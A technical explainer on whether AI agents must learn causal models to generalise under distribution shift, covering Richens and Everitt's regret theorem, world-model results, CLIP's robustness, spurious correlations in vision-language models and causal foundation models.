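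A doctor with a regret of up to δ may switch at any point where the painkiller's average value is within δ of zero. The observer then knows only that p lies between (1 − δ)/(3q) and (1 + δ)/(3q). With δ = 0.1, the ranges for Y are 54% to 66% with X and 36% to 44% without it, so the observer can tell that X affects Y. With δ = 0.3, the ranges are 42% to 78% and 28% to 52%. Because these overlap, the observer can no longer be sure that X affects Y.

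Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. They allowed the agent a regret of up to 30% of the difference in expected utility between its two decisions. The procedure still found the right direction of causation in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. But the agents were programmed rather than trained. The program calculated the best decision and chose at random between the two when the other was within the permitted regret. The simulation therefore confirms that such decisions contain causal information, but it doesn't show whether training on varied data would produce agents this good.

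### What the theorem requires

An agent that isn't told about the shift has a harder task than one that is, so it needs at least the same knowledge. A causal model alone is not enough for it, because it doesn't know what has changed. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes agents that handle this by keeping a probability for every combination of possible shift and current state. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), the agent sees only its own history, so whatever it knows about its environment has to be in its memory.

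The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its utility. This assumption fits classification and forecasting, but not most control tasks or medical models whose predictions change patients' treatment. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such cases. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it in 2025 to sequences of decisions that affect the environment.

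The strongest assumption is that the agent adapts to every mixture of interventions on every variable. No real model has been shown to do this. An agent that adapts to fewer changes may need only part of the causal model.

Low regret is also a higher standard than stable accuracy. In the example with C, Y and the blood marker E := aY + N₃, the causal predictor has an error of 1 for every value of a. When a is known, the best predictor is (C + aE)/(1 + a²), with an error of 1/(1 + a²). This error is 0.5 at a = 1 and 0.1 at a = 3, so the causal predictor's regret rises from 0.5 to 0.9. An agent can keep its regret low only if it knows how the marker depends on the disease and adjusts when that dependence changes. A model can therefore be robust, in the sense that its worst-case risk is bounded, and still represent very little of the causal graph.

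The theorem also does not guarantee that varied training will produce a causal model. Data from one environment generally do not show the direction of causation, as with storks and births, and Richens and Everitt point out that no algorithm can then guarantee low regret under shifts in both inputs and outcome. Unlabelled inputs from changed environments can in principle help identify the direction, because a change to the outcome alters the distribution of the inputs only if the outcome causes them. Whether a model can learn causes therefore depends on whether its training data include the effects of interventions, and even a large collection from many sources may not include them.

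Even when the theorem applies, it only describes what an observer could work out from the agent's behaviour. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that this takes unlimited exact queries, and that the theorem doesn't establish whether or how the agent represents the causal model internally. The observer must also know the agent's goal, because a doctor who seldom gives painkillers may believe that Y is rare or may dislike prescribing them.

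### Many goals in one environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked what an agent must know to pursue many goals in a single environment. The environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can observe fully, and each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. A goal of depth n is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. Suppose the agent's chance of achieving any goal of this depth is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine every transition probability P to within

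√( 2P(1 − P) / [(n − 1)(1 − δ)] ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the margin is 24 percentage points at n = 11 and 7 points at n = 101. For an event with a probability of 1%, the margin at n = 101 is 1.5 points, more than the probability itself. Such an agent can therefore be ignorant of rare events.

As in the earlier proof, the observer offers choices and watches for the agent to switch from one option to the other. For example, a robot might have to decide in advance whether to aim for a machine to start on more than 60 of 100 attempts or on at most 60. Its choice reveals which outcome is more likely. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate goals need not know any transition probabilities.

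In their experiment, agents learned from random actions in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Although every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, the transition probabilities recovered from the agents' choices were accurate on average. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of goals the agents had learned to handle. Later work weakened the assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) requires good performance only on average, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random.

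The transition probabilities describe what follows each action, but they generally don't show which of two simultaneous changes caused the other. If exposure and a blood marker change in the same step, the probabilities are consistent with either one causing the other. An agent could achieve every goal without knowing which is the cause, but it would need to know if somebody then intervened on the marker. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. So a large model's success on many tasks is weaker evidence of causal knowledge than success under many distribution shifts.

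### Varied images and the robustness of CLIP

The first version of the CLIP network was pretrained on 400 million captioned images from the web. ImageNet classifiers typically lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected in nearly the same way as the original ones. CLIP lost about 6. Other models' accuracy under a shift follows a line when plotted against their standard test accuracy, and CLIP also scored above this line on several other shifts. Researchers call this advantage effective robustness.

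CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested possible explanations for its robustness separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They did not need to test the amount of data, because changing it only moves a model along the line. To test the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained some models on these captions and others on ordinary class labels for the same images. Both kinds of model followed roughly the same line.

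The researchers also did the reverse. They started with about 15 million Flickr images on which CLIP training does produce extra robustness, and removed nearly all the language. A network first learned from the images alone, then learned to classify using labels they got by searching the captions for class names. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP training. Changing the wording of the text prompts or using CLIP's type of training objective on ImageNet made little or no difference to effective robustness. The main remaining explanation was the variety of the training images.

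The variety of CLIP's training data could help it on the shifted test sets. These sets contain sketches, artworks and household objects in unusual positions, and the web contains plenty of sketches and artworks. A test that is out of distribution for an ImageNet classifier may therefore be much closer to CLIP's training data. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that no single training source made CLIP models more robust to every visual factor, such as shape or pattern, as one would expect if robustness depended on which factors each source covered. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), a follow-up on CLIP's training data, notes that further training on one distribution can improve accuracy there while making a model less robust to shifts.

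### Misleading cues in vision-language models

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested whether training on much of the web is enough to stop models from depending on spurious correlations. They started with 11,225 multiple-choice questions about images that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o proposed a misleading feature for 1,717 of these errors, and human reviewers accepted 194 of these proposals. For instance, a model might say that it is raining because someone is holding an umbrella, although the sun is visible.

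To check each case, the researchers generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same. They kept a case if any of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate with the feature present. This left 124 types of spurious correlation. With so few images, some may have passed by chance. A model that is right 60% of the time with or without the feature would show such a drop in about 13% of cases.

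The table gives the accuracy of five of the 15 models tested. The ordinary questions are a random sample from the same sources.

| Model | Original images | Generated images with the feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 47% | 83% |
| o3 | 29% | 50% | 85% |
| o4-mini | 33% | 51% | 82% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 34% | 43% | 80% |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 38% | 43% | 73% |
| Guessing | 41% | 41% | 41% |

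GPT-4o's score on the original images is low by design, because the researchers chose images it had gotten wrong. The generated images are a fairer test, and all 15 models still scored at least 30 points lower on them than on ordinary questions. A prompt that warned GPT-4o about misleading features raised its accuracy on the generated images from 43% to 58%. These models are now several generations old, so the scores are evidence that broad training had not removed such errors at the time, but they are little evidence of how often current models make them.

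Yang and colleagues also trained two of the models further on some types of spurious correlation and tested them on other types. The next table gives Llama's accuracy first and Qwen's second.

| Further training on | Original images, unseen types | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42% / 35% | 73% / 81% |
| Original images | 59% / 46% | 66% / 81% |
| Generated images with the feature | 80% / 78% | 57% / 67% |
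| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71% / 65% | 65% / 74% |
| Ordinary questions | 49% / 34% | 71% / 80% |

Training on generated images roughly doubled the models' accuracy on types of spurious correlation that the training did not include, but lowered their accuracy on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of attending to the whole scene, and that accuracy on ordinary questions fell because shortcuts had helped the models answer them.

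A less flattering explanation is that the model learned to avoid the obvious answer, which was wrong in every one of these training images. That would be a new spurious rule, and it would fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Testing the model on the generated images without the misleading feature could help decide between the two explanations. A model that learned to examine the scene should do well on both versions of an image, while one that avoids obvious answers should do worse when the misleading feature is removed.

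### Pretraining on simulated causal systems

Photographs and text rarely record what somebody changed, but a simulation can. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, review networks that learn to estimate causal effects from simulated data. The training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random structural causal model.
2. Generate a dataset from it without intervening.
3. Intervene on one variable, the treatment, and calculate the effect on the outcome.
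4. Train the network to predict this effect from the dataset in step 2.

A user can then give the network a new dataset and get an estimate without further training. The network's developers supplied causal assumptions by choosing which systems to simulate, even though the network receives no causal graph for the new data.

That choice matters in the stork example. Without a record of land area, the earlier numbers fit both a system in which releasing storks has no effect and one in which it raises the chance of many births by 48 percentage points, from 26% to 74%. A network trained on both systems equally often should estimate the average, 24 points, which is wrong in either case, and more data on storks and births would not change that estimate. A network trained only on the second system would give an estimate of 48 points with high confidence.

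CausalPFN trains only on simulated systems where the recorded variables account for all confounding. Its estimates converge to the true effect as the dataset grows if and only if the simulated systems leave no ambiguity about that effect. Do-PFN also trains on ambiguous systems, so that it can report more uncertainty when hidden confounding is possible.

Stith and colleagues compared three of these networks with conventional methods on two partly simulated datasets based on a study of a job-training programme. The table gives the error in the estimated average effect as a percentage of the true effect. The T-learner fits separate models to treated and untreated people and compares their predictions. Inverse probability weighting gives more weight to people whose treatment was unlikely given their characteristics.

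| Method | Larger dataset | Smaller dataset |
|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 17% | 24% |
| Do-PFN | 88% | 89% |
| CausalFM | 94% | 95% |
| T-learner | 28% | 4% |
| Inverse probability weighting | 15% | 8% |

CausalPFN was competitive and took about 18 seconds, compared with half an hour for the tuned T-learner. The other two networks estimated effects close to zero. The benchmark's construction guaranteed no hidden confounding, so all the methods had an easier task than most users would.

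Distribution shift is also a problem for these networks when they are applied to causal systems unlike those in their training. Stith and colleagues cite work that found biased estimates in some networks, apparently because the simulated systems used to train them contained too little confounding. They also describe CSIvA, an early network for inferring causal graphs, which did poorly on kinds of causal structure absent from its training and improved when later researchers trained it on more varied structures. Broader training helps these networks because every training example includes the true result of an intervention.

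### Telling mechanisms from coverage

A model that has learned a mechanism and a model whose training data covered the shift can perform equally well until they are tested beyond that coverage. Suppose two models train on data from many laboratories, where the coefficient a in E := aY + N₃ lies between −1 and 1 and each laboratory reports its value of a. One model learns the formula (C + aE)/(1 + a²) for predicting Y. The other stores the best predictor for each value of a in the training data and uses the one for the nearest value. The two models perform almost equally well when a is between −1 and 1. At a = 3, the first has an error of 0.1, while the second uses the predictor for a = 1, which is (C + E)/2, and has an error of 1.5.

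A model can also be tested on combinations of interventions. If each of ten yes-or-no variables can be left alone, reversed, or set to yes or no, there are about a million combinations, even before mixing them. No training set is likely to cover them all. But if each variable has at most two direct causes, a causal model needs no more than 40 probabilities to predict the result of every combination. A model that trains on a small fraction of the combinations and then does well on randomly chosen ones has probably learned something like the causal mechanisms. An even sharper test, suggested by Richens and Everitt's proof, is to check whether the model's decisions switch at the right mixture of interventions.

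Such tests require knowing what the training data contained, which outsiders usually don't know for commercial models. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a system that cannot have been in the data. But if the prompt describes the system's mechanisms, a correct answer shows only that the model can reason with a causal model it was given. To test whether it can learn one, researchers would have to give it observations from several environments, withhold the causal graph, and ask about an intervention that none of those environments contained.

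Researchers with access to a model's internals can also intervene on them. Richens and Everitt point to a 2022 experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered it, the predicted moves changed to fit the new position, even for positions outside the training distribution. This is better evidence of a learned mechanism than a test score, but Othello is a small game and the researchers already knew its rules, so they could tell which internal changes to make and how the predictions should change.
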